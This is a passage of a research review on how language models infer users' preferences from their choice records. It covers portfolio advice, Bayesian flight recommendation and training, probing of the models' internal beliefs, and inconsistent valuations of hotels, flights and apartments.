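A model might fail to learn β because it can't be inferred from the record. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the same records to three standard machine-learning methods with no built-in knowledge of investing.

Nearest neighbours finds up to five past rounds with the most similar prices and averages what the customer bought in them. A random forest builds many decision trees, each splitting the past rounds by price, and averages their predictions. Support vector regression fits a smooth curve from prices to purchases, ignoring small errors. All three predict how much of A the customer will buy, and the rest of the budget goes to B.

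All three methods improved across almost the whole grid as the record grew from 5 choices to 125. Support vector regression improved the most. For most customers, its utility loss after 125 choices was less than 5 percent of its loss after 5. The longer records therefore contained information that GPT-5 and Gemini did not use.

The simulated records are in fact even more informative than this. Taking logarithms turns the formula for the best purchase into a straight line:

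log(x_A / x_B) = (1/ρ) × [log(p_B / p_A) − log(1 + β)].

An adviser who knew the formula could find both ρ and β exactly from just two rounds, as long as A is cheaper by a different amount in each and the customer takes some risk in both. The language models had to find the pattern without the formula, but so did the three simpler methods.

The measure of improvement also favoured these methods. With only five past rounds, nearest neighbours mostly has to copy purchases made at quite different prices, so its early advice will be inaccurate. If its error fell from 40 percent to 8 percent, its ratio would be 0.2. An adviser whose error stayed at 4 percent would have a worse ratio, 1, despite being more accurate throughout. The comparison shows that the data were sufficient, but the ratios alone don't show that a customer with a short record should prefer nearest neighbours to GPT-5.

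The simple methods also recovered some parameters poorly. The random forest was inaccurate for β between 0 and 0.3. For some customers with a β of −0.9 and a low ρ, support vector regression's error in β was 11 times as large after 125 choices as after five. These customers put almost everything into the cheaper asset at any price, so many values of β predict nearly identical purchases, and an error in β does them little harm.

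Clean records also don't show how any of these methods would cope with people who contradict themselves. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven sets of choices from surveys of real people, on matters such as trains, cars, beer and credit cards, to compare two approaches. In one, a language model predicted each person's next choice directly from the earlier ones. In the other, the language model only made an initial guess about what such a person would pay for, say, an hour's less travel, and a statistical model revised that guess by Bayesian updating as choices came in. Direct prediction was never significantly better, and on one dataset it was 18 percentage points less accurate. A language model may therefore be more useful for supplying general knowledge about people than for calculating a particular person's preferences from their record.

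### Misleading single choices and even splits

GPT-5 could give worse advice after seeing one past choice than after seeing none. One simulated customer, with β = −0.1 and ρ = 0.2, puts nearly everything into whichever asset is cheaper. In the only recorded round, A cost 1.94 and B cost 6.77, and the customer bought 51.2 of A and 0.06 of B. This choice is consistent with preferring either the cheaper asset or A itself.

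GPT-5 recommended buying almost only A, even when A was much more expensive. Those recommendations were dominated, so an adviser that avoided dominated choices would have rejected the "buy A" rule from the start. GPT-5's default advice to buy the cheaper asset would have suited this customer well at most prices.

After seeing five choices, GPT-5 stopped giving dominated advice and recommended putting nearly everything into the cheaper asset, as the customer would. But the researchers estimated a positive β from this much better advice, although the customer's β was negative. Their method fits the logarithm of the ratio between the two amounts, which becomes extreme when one amount is close to zero, so all-or-nothing recommendations can distort the estimates. Some of GPT-5's apparent failure to learn β may come from the estimation method rather than from bad advice.

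In other cases, the advice itself was poor. For a customer with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, after seeing 25 choices, GPT-5 recommended roughly the reverse of the best allocations, with more of the expensive asset and less of the cheap one. After 125 choices, it recommended nearly equal amounts of both assets whatever the prices, although this customer wants that only when the prices are close. For a similar customer with β = 0.2, its advice was scattered after five choices. After 125, it recommended an even split at almost all prices and a single asset at the most extreme ones.

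Some customers don't want the safety of buying equal amounts. The table gives the share of the budget that three customers would waste at prices of 2 and 5 if they followed GPT-5's default advice or bought equal amounts. The figures come from the disappointment aversion formula.

| Customer | Best purchase | Wasted by buying only the cheaper asset | Wasted by buying equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
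| β = 0.1, ρ = 0.45 | 35.6 of A, 5.7 of B | 24.2% | 16.6% |
| β = 0.9, ρ = 0.45 | 21.2 of A, 11.5 of B | 50.4% | 1.9% |
| β = 0.1, ρ = 0.2 | 48.0 of A, 0.8 of B | 1.0% | 28.5% |

The customer in the bottom row is the one whose advice drifted to an even split. At these prices, this customer would lose almost nothing by following the advice GPT-5 gives with no record of past choices, but more than a quarter of the budget by following its advice after 125 choices. The drift can't be a return to GPT-5's default, because the default is the opposite extreme.

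Kim and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The averages also slightly understate these failures, because equal purchases at every price imply a very large ρ, and the researchers discarded and redrew any set of recommendations whose estimated β or ρ was above 5. This affected 1.86 percent of GPT-5's sets, 0.41 percent of Gemini's and 2.56 percent of Claude's. These shares are small overall but could be large for particular types of customer. The researchers kept the corresponding 7.58 percent for support vector regression, which favours the language models in the comparison.

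### Default preferences

When a record is missing or too short to be informative, the advice depends on the model's default preferences. GPT-4's default advice was moderately risk averse, while GPT-5's ignored risk and maximised expected return, so a customer who gave no information would have received quite different portfolios from the two models.

Training in mathematical reasoning may explain the change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models' choices between pairs of gambles with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before they answer, made choices that correlated with the agent's at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Among open models that differed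 in their training, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the group that followed expected payoff.

People's choices correlated with the imaginary agent's at only 0.14. The gap is usually smaller, because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which seem to have brought out people's departures from expected payoff especially strongly. Still, a model that is better at mathematics may start further from what an ordinary client wants, since maximising expected return is the right answer to many textbook problems but a poor guess at what a cautious client would choose.

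The July 2026 study *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reached a different result, since all twelve of its models were risk averse. Each model chose between two portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the return varies), both in percent. The researchers then estimated how heavily each model penalised risk, using the formula

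value = μ − b × (σ² + μ²).

The paper's symbol for the penalty b is β, which here measures risk aversion, not disappointment. Estimates of b ranged nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

A client might be choosing between a safer portfolio, with an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a riskier one, with 10 percent and 25 percent. At Qwen's estimated b of 0.0031, the safer portfolio is worth 5.6 and the riskier one 7.8, so Qwen's estimated preferences favour the riskier one. At Ministral's estimated b of 0.0114, the values are 4.4 and 1.7, so its estimated preferences favour the safer one. Models from the same company also differed, with estimates of 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini.

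The two findings are compatible because the July study used models that answered without reasoning first, and it limited each answer to a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Its prompt also asked which portfolio the model itself preferred, not which one it would recommend to a customer. Either difference could change the default. Running GPT-5 on the July study's portfolios, with and without reasoning, would help separate their effects.

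The order of the options was one of the irrelevant features that swayed these models. When options A and B were the same portfolio, several models chose one label almost every time. The researchers corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. When two investments are nearly tied, the recommendation may therefore depend on which one the user lists first.

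Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude to risk carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. In each task, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose how boldly to act, which separated its attitude to risk from its perception of it. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

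Six models are too few to settle the question. Across all six, the ranking in the drone task did not correlate significantly with the other rankings, and the perfect agreement appears only when Grok 4 is left out. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the 100 people who did the same tasks. This narrower range may matter more for recommendations, because switching between models would not cover the range of attitudes among clients.

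Models also have defaults about how to divide money, not just about risk. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied games in which one player decides how to split money with another. Most models tended to choose equal splits, and their estimated inequality aversion was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. The models' choices moved closer to maximising their own payoff when the researchers hid the social setting of the game or directly adjusted the models' internal calculations.

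A company can also change the default by further training. The July study trained Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios not used in training, the resulting models had estimated levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456. This is far more precise than anything GPT-5 achieved from a choice record, but it required thousands of training examples built from a known utility function. A company could use this method to set a sensible default for an advisory service, then use each client's choice record to adjust the advice.

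### Testing an adviser

Based on their results, Kim and colleagues recommend that an evaluation use decisions that are not in the record, and report how much worse off the advice leaves the customer as well as how far it is from the best purchase. They also recommend both comparing purchases directly and estimating the underlying preferences. The customer whose advice improved while the estimated β had the wrong sign is a good reason to report both.

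They also recommend testing many types of customer and reporting the worst results, since a good average can hide people the model serves badly. GPT-5 gave the typical customer excellent advice, but it gave someone with the same β and a lower ρ an even split that wasted over a quarter of the budget. Comparing the model with simple methods on the same records helps explain a failure. If the simple methods succeed, the model is at fault, but if they fail too, the record may not contain enough information.

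Researchers could also use the procedure to test other preferences, for example by simulating customers who divide money between an earlier and a later payment. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that GPT might learn how patient a person is in general and miss an extra preference for immediate rewards, just as it learned risk aversion but not disappointment aversion.

They add that a firm could use the procedure with real clients by treating their past choices as the target, even if no utility function explains those choices. An adviser that copied the Dutch participant's habit of overpaying would then score well, so the firm would also need a standard that doesn't depend on past choices, such as a rule against dominated choices.

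For everyday use, the researchers suggest watching for advice that changes a lot when the prompt changes slightly or the record of past choices grows. The system should then ask the customer more questions or fall back on conservative advice that respects basic constraints. The operator has to specify that fallback in advance, because GPT-5 advises unknown customers to put their whole budget into one asset.

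## Booking flights for a user whose preferences must be inferred

In the portfolio experiments, an adviser who knew the formula could have worked out a simulated customer's tastes exactly from two rounds. Usually, though, a few choices fit many different tastes, and a good adviser has to weigh how likely each one is. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this, and a simple flight-booking task lets researchers measure how far language models fall short of it.

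### Learning from a choice with Bayes' rule

Suppose an adviser knows that a traveller is one of two kinds. One kind cares about price and the other about time, and each follows their taste 90 percent of the time. The adviser starts by treating the two as equally likely. The traveller then picks a cheap, slow flight over a fast, expensive one. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each kind by the chance that this kind of traveller would have made that choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

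P(cares about price) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second cheap choice raises this to 98.8 percent, while a fast choice instead returns it to 50 percent. Each cheap choice multiplies the odds by 9 and each fast choice divides them by 9, so the order of the choices doesn't matter.

If there is a 90 percent chance that the traveller cares about price rather than time, the adviser should usually recommend the cheaper flight. But if that flight saves only $10 and takes six hours longer, the 10 percent chance that the traveller cares about time may outweigh the saving. A Bayesian adviser therefore rates each flight for each kind of traveller and averages the ratings, weighted by probability, because assuming the most likely kind too early would ignore the other possibilities.

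### Five rounds of flights

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) have language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then tells the model which flight they prefer. For each feature, a user can have a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. This gives 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences at all.

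After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights. They compare it with a Bayesian assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updates the probabilities after every choice. The table shows how often each adviser picked the user's preferred flight. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| Adviser | After one round | After five rounds |
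|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 37% | 37% |
| People | 39% | 47% |

The fair target for accuracy is 81 percent rather than 100, because five choices aren't enough to determine four separate preferences. Llama 3 (70B) learned the most of the language models, but its accuracy after five rounds only matched the Bayesian assistant's after one. Human participants, who advised 48 of the simulated users, improved more than most of the models.

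Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did presenting the flights as plain numbers. Extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help either, so the short record wasn't the main problem.

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The task punishes that assumption severely, because as many of the simulated users prefer expensive flights as prefer cheap ones. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to play the user instead, the untrained models did well from the start, though they still didn't improve from round to round. The researchers think this is because real travellers' preferences are predictable.

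General knowledge of this kind is most useful before the first choice. Arcanjo and colleagues used a language model to supply the starting guess for a Bayesian learner. The guess always beat an uninformed start, but on three of their seven datasets, a single observed choice was enough to eliminate its advantage in accuracy. The ranges the model gave for its guesses were also far too narrow. In one dataset, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the learner adapted to new choices as quickly as with a standard fixed range.

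### Newer models and longer records

Google and OpenAI have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and it is unclear how current models would do on the flight task. The nearest test of 2026 models, *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses records of daily life. Forty-two people logged their meals, work, shopping and leisure for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then asked 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict the answers.

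Average accuracy rose from 34.8 percent with no information about the person to 47.2 percent with the full log. No model exceeded 55.0 percent with the log alone. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score, 73.2 percent, when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary based on their survey answers.

So the records help current models. Qiu and colleagues could calculate an ideal adviser's score for flights, but no one can do that here. Some of the missing accuracy may reflect preferences that a month of behaviour doesn't reveal. The logs were also more informative than real ones would be, because about half of the events were synthetic additions, some written to express the person's survey answers. Removing these events lowered accuracy with the log by 2 to 11 points in the four models the researchers checked.

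Two studies from July 2026 also found limited gains from a user's history. In *Rushes* (2026), which tests predictions of players' choices in games, a player's history raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30.9 to 34.2 percent. A standard recommendation method that looks for patterns across many users' choices reached 37.7 percent. In *APeB* (2026), which tests how well models pick products for a particular user, increasing the history from 60 records to 240 didn't improve performance. GPT-5's portfolio advice also levelled off, but the cause may be different in *APeB*, since older purchases can be less relevant to the next one.

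### Training on guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues then tried to teach three small open models this skill, using ten five-round conversations for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it was the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The models that imitated the Bayesian assistant were more accurate in the final round, as the table shows.

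| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2, right answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 (8B), untrained | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3, right answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3, Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), untrained | 37% | 36% | 43% |
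| Qwen 2.5, right answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5, Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayesian assistant's recommendations are better training material than right answers, even though some of them are wrong. Suppose two users see the same three flights in the first round, and one wants the cheapest while the other wants the fastest. Training on right answers pushes the model to recommend a different flight to each, although their conversations so far are identical. The Bayesian assistant recommends the same flight to both and changes its recommendation only when a choice gives it a reason to, so the model can learn a rule that connects the evidence to the recommendation.

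With enough examples, the conflicting right answers should average out and teach a model much the same thing as the guesses, so the guesses probably help by letting it learn faster from limited data. Qiu and colleagues had predicted that the guesses would work better because they would teach a model to stay uncertain and update. They also tested two other explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

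The trained Gemma models also became sensitive to how informative a choice was. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals a lot about the user's attitude to price, while a choice between flights that differ in every way reveals less about their attitude to any one feature. The untrained model's accuracy didn't reflect this difference. The model trained on Bayesian guesses was the most sensitive to it.

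None of the models in the table had trained on hotels or shopping. The hotel task closely resembles the flight task, with four features such as price and distance from the centre. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products, and the user may want something as specific as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The gains in shopping are impressive, although training directly on shopping data worked even better.

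However, only part of the transferred skill is Bayesian. Training Qwen on right answers to the flight task raised its shopping accuracy by 23 points, and training on Bayesian guesses added only 3 more. Much of what transferred may simply be a tendency to use the user's feedback.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model can give poor advice because it misjudged the user's preferences or because it judged them correctly and then chose badly. Qiu and colleagues found signs of the second problem. They had the simulated user ask the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated the best flight from the answers. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the model for a flight directly.

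In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at identifying which of four types of viewer had given a series of film ratings, but not reliably better at predicting how that viewer would rate another film.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside Qiu and colleagues' trained models, mainly Gemma. In conversations that the models hadn't trained on, the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses agreed with that assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model trained on right answers. The first model's errors were also more sensible, since it leaned more strongly towards the assistant's second choice than its third.

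Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to read the probabilities of different user preferences from these numbers. In both trained models, the probabilities became readable at around layers 15 to 25 of 42 and remained so in later layers. They were closer to the Bayesian assistant's probabilities in the model trained on that assistant's guesses. Before the last round, the difference was 0.25 for that model and 0.40 for the other, where 0 is a perfect match.

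Beliefs that can be read from the model's internal numbers may not affect its recommendation, so the researchers tested this by changing the beliefs. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal numbers over 500 conversations in which the Bayesian assistant was most confident about the user's preference. They then blended this average into the model's numbers in another conversation, across eight layers and 33 tokens. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief would change the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, and stay the same otherwise.

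The model trained on Bayesian guesses gave the right response 77 percent of the time, weighting both kinds of case equally. The other model scored 52 percent, close to chance. Random numbers of the same size barely changed the answers, so the effect came from the belief rather than the disturbance. But the beliefs only partly determine the recommendation. Changing them at a single layer and token had no effect, and in the upper layers the researchers could still read the beliefs but couldn't use them to steer the advice.

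The researchers also fed the beliefs they had read from each model into the Bayesian assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement rose only from 84 to 86 percent, so it was already using its beliefs about as well as it could. For the model trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent. That model had therefore learned more about its users than its recommendations showed. This is good evidence that Bayesian training improves both the beliefs and their use, at least in small models trained on this same task.

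### Choosing what to ask

In the flight task, the adviser has to learn from whatever choices come up. A better adviser would also pick which questions to ask. A natural measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the adviser's uncertainty.

If a traveller is equally likely to care about price or time, their choice between a cheap flight and a fast one has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. About 0.47 bits of this arises because the traveller chooses against their own preference 10 percent of the time, so asking them to choose gives the adviser an expected 0.53 bits of information about that preference. Once the adviser is 90 percent sure of the preference, asking the same question again gives only 0.21 bits. A question that both kinds of traveller would answer alike gives no information at any stage.

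In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to imitate a Bayesian program that picks questions in this way. In one of their tasks, a simulated user values eight attributes of films. The model asks ten questions, each comparing two films the user has seen, and then recommends one of 40 unseen films. Before training, its recommendation was on average halfway down the user's ranking, no better than chance. After training, it was 10 percent of the way down, compared with 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the published results for this benchmark.

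The good result depended on training the model to write out its estimates of the user's preferences. Each training example included the Bayesian program's current estimate of how much the user valued each attribute and, at the end, a score for every film. A model trained this way found the user's favourite unseen film 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for a model trained only on the questions and final recommendations. The second model's questions had still drawn out much of the necessary information, since the researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by applying Bayes' rule to its conversations.

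Good questions also mattered. When the model imitated a program that asked random questions, it found the favourite only 17.6 percent of the time, even with written beliefs.

Written preferences are less clearly useful when the history is long and messy. *APeB* replaced users' raw histories with a list of preferences that GPT-5.2 had extracted from them. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 23.2 to 24.4 percent and left GPT-5.2's own accuracy almost unchanged. The test had only 500 sessions, so such small differences are weak evidence.

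Li and colleagues also found that the skill did not transfer to new kinds of task, but their other tasks were decoding logic circuits and guessing words. These are much less like recommending a film than recommending a hotel is like recommending a flight, so their finding doesn't contradict the success with hotels and shopping.

### When the user makes mistakes

The simulated users always chose flights and films according to their preferences, but the 500 human users in Qiu and colleagues' experiment sometimes made choices that conflicted with the preferences they had stated. As a result, all the advisers did worse with the human users than the trained models had done with simulated ones. An adviser's conclusions from these choices depend on how often it assumes people choose against their preferences.

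Language models may underestimate how often people make mistakes when choosing. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

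In another experiment, the models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and 0.97 with people's rankings. People tend to treat other people's choices as more rational than they are, which may be why the models' inferences seem natural to us.

This second experiment is weaker evidence about mistakes than it may appear. The rational model already allowed for some noise, since it treated the better option as more likely to be chosen but not certain. A ranking also shows only which choice is stronger evidence, not how confident the model would be after seeing it. The evidence that models underestimate noise therefore comes mainly from the gambles, where some of the gap could reflect people's dislike of risk rather than their mistakes.

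If a model makes this error, it will become confident too quickly. Suppose a traveller follows their taste only 70 percent of the time and has chosen the cheap flight twice. An adviser who knows this should be 84 percent sure that the traveller cares about price, dropping to 70 percent if the traveller next chooses the fast flight. An adviser who assumes 99 percent reliability would be 99.99 percent sure after the two cheap choices and still 99 percent sure after the fast one, and would see almost no value in asking another question.

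The error can also lead a model to mistake a slip for a preference. Suppose one traveller in 100 likes paying more, and a new user picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights. If people follow their preferences 90 percent of the time, the chance that this user likes paying more is only 8 percent. If they do so 99 percent of the time, it is 50 percent, and if they never slip, it is 100 percent. The same ambiguity arose with GPT-4 and the Dutch participant who bought more of the pricier asset in 8 of 25 rounds, although a choice repeated that often is harder to dismiss as a slip.

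Qiu and colleagues' trained models performed fairly well despite human inconsistency. Those trained on a Bayesian assistant's guesses improved from round to round and were more accurate with human users than the assistant itself. The researchers take this as a sign that language models can be more robust to noise than an exact program whose assumptions don't hold.

Allowing for noise correctly still slows learning, because each choice then counts for less. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulated 200 users who compared pairs of answers from language models, with some randomness in their choices. A Bayesian learner used the comparisons to decide which model should answer each user's later questions. It had closed 29 percent of the gap to a system that knew the user's tastes exactly after 10 comparisons, and 58 percent after 40.

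## Valuing hotels, flights and apartments on a user's behalf

An adviser can recommend the best of three flights by ranking them, but to decide whether a traveller should pay $80 more for the shortest one, the adviser needs to know how much money the time saved is worth to that traveller. Developers have begun to build systems that get these values from a language model and then choose on the user's behalf. This works only if the model's judgments reflect one stable set of preferences.

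### Inferring values from choices between rooms

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make 240 choices, each between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in six other features, such as the view and access to the hotel's club. In the prompt, they told the model that the user relied on it for all decisions and that it could answer only A or B.

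The researchers then fitted a logit model, a standard formula for explaining choices. It gives each room a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

score = sum of (feature × its weight) − price × price weight

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The fitted weights are those that best explain the 240 choices. Suppose club access has a weight of 2 and each Hong Kong dollar has a weight of 0.0025. Club access then makes up for 2/0.0025 = HK$800 of extra price, which is the willingness to pay for it. If two rooms are otherwise identical and the one with access costs HK$800 more, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If it costs HK$400 more, its chance rises to 73 percent.

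The table gives the models' values in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt contained nothing about the user, so they reflect the models' default preferences. Each model's value is the average of two runs with the rooms in opposite orders. The guests' values come from a 2015 study of people staying at the hotel.

| Feature | Guests | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
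| One floor higher | 22 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Club access | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 226 | 421 | 258 | 161 |
| Free smartphone | 164 | 1,273 | 378 | 159 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

All three models valued club access and a refundable booking far more than the guests did. Llama valued a refundable booking nearly 12 times as much as they did. But the models valued a harbour view less than half as much as the guests. Reusens and colleagues compare the models with the guests without treating the guests' values as correct, since another group of travellers might want different things.

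One possible explanation is that the models' values reflect posted prices. Models learn from text, which contains many such prices but few records of what people would have been willing to pay. Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation* reports that the hotel charged an extra HK$400 for a harbour view, HK$980 for club access and HK$960 for a refundable booking. Eight of the nine model values for these features are closer to the hotel's charge than to the guests' valuation. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only three features at one hotel, and the hotel's charge for the club covered some services that the experiment left out.

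*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a larger study, also found values above the human range. It had 28 models choose between New York hotels, again without information about the user. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, an extra point on a ten-point review score was worth between $68 and $1,071 a night. Estimates for people, which come from studies with different methods, reach about $61.

### One formula, many sets of values

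Within a single prompt format, the formula fitted the larger models' choices well. On a scale from 0 (the features explain nothing) to 1 (a perfect fit), Llama scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 0.92. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models, but left them out of the main results because of problems such as always picking the first room or appearing to prefer higher prices. Their findings therefore apply only to models whose choices made some economic sense.

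But the values changed with the wording. The value of club access fell by almost half on average in all three models when the prompt no longer explained that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets roughly doubled the value of a harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some change is reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. But simple paraphrases also changed the values, slightly for Gemini and so much for Llama that some became negative.

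Kireyev found that the prompt's format affected the dollar amounts more than the direction of the preferences. Asking Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. But the six models that Kireyev retested still preferred better reviews and lower prices under almost every version of the prompt, and the same models tended to value reviews most. An adviser may therefore identify that a user would pay for quality without reliably estimating how much.

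### Adding earlier choices to the prompt

Reusens and colleagues also added three of the user's earlier choices to the prompt. When the user had taken the cheaper room each time, the values generally fell in all three models, including the inflated value of club access. Three choices of the more expensive room had a much stronger effect, multiplying the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.1 for Gemini.

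Gemini's new value was roughly HK$8,000 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Willingness to pay is a feature's weight divided by the price weight, so it becomes very large when the model almost ignores price, whether or not the user would pay that much. In the earlier example, reducing the price weight to a tenth raises the value of club access from HK$800 to HK$8,000, while the weight on access stays at 2.

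Seeing the user choose cheaper rooms didn't always lower the values. One example in which the user chose the cheaper of two very different rooms lowered every value for Llama and Gemini, but raised every value except the minibar's for GPT-4o. Three examples of cheaper choices raised the value of a harbour view in all three models. That may have been a sensible inference. The researchers generated the rooms in these examples at random, and if the cheaper ones happened to have harbour views, the choices would be evidence that the user likes views as well as low prices.

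These results show that a record can change the values a lot, usually in the expected direction. But we can't tell whether the values changed by the right amount, because the researchers didn't give the imaginary user any fixed tastes. Kim and colleagues fixed their simulated investors' preferences in advance, so they could measure how far the advice was from those preferences.

### Two questions that should agree

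In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) kept the user and the items the same and changed only the question. This largely rules out new information as the only reason the model's values change when the prompt does. Their prompts described the user in one or two sentences, for example as someone who wants a short trip but still cares about the price.

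One question, the value question, asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other, the comparison question, gives two items with their prices and asks how much to add to the second price so that the user would like both offers equally. A negative answer means the second price would have to fall.

The answers are linked if the user's utility from an offer is the item's value minus its price. Let V_A and V_B be the values of the two items, p_A and p_B their prices, and r the answer to the comparison question. Adding r to the second price makes the offers equally good:

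V_B − (p_B + r) = V_A − p_A

and so

r = (V_B − p_B) − (V_A − p_A).

The value question supplies everything on the right-hand side, so it predicts the answer to the comparison question.

In an invented example, flight A takes eight hours and costs $200, and flight B takes five hours and costs $300. When asked about each flight separately, a model estimates that the user would pay up to $260 for A and $400 for B. The user would then gain $60 from buying A and $100 from buying B, so B's price could rise by $40 before the two were equal. But when asked to compare the offers directly, the model gives −$20, meaning that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. The two answers differ by $60 and lead to different recommendations, B in the first case and A in the second.

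No pair of values for the two flights can reproduce all three answers. The best compromise is $280 for A and $380 for B, which misses each answer by $20. It also makes the two offers equally good, which neither set of answers implied.

### How large the contradictions were

Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a user in each domain. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, and they averaged the 15 answers so that random variation between replies would not be mistaken for a contradiction. For each combination of model, domain and description, they looked for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers, as in the compromise above.

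The table gives the remaining typical error (the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily) as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns show how many of 48 pairs of offers had a statistically detectable disagreement between the answers to the value and comparison questions, and in how many the two answers clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreements | Opposite offers |
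|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The average errors ranged from $8 to $18 for flights, $38 to $142 for a month's rent, and $104 to $247 for a night in a hotel. The researchers could rule out a single set of values in all nine combinations of domain and description for five of the models, and in four of the nine for Qwen.

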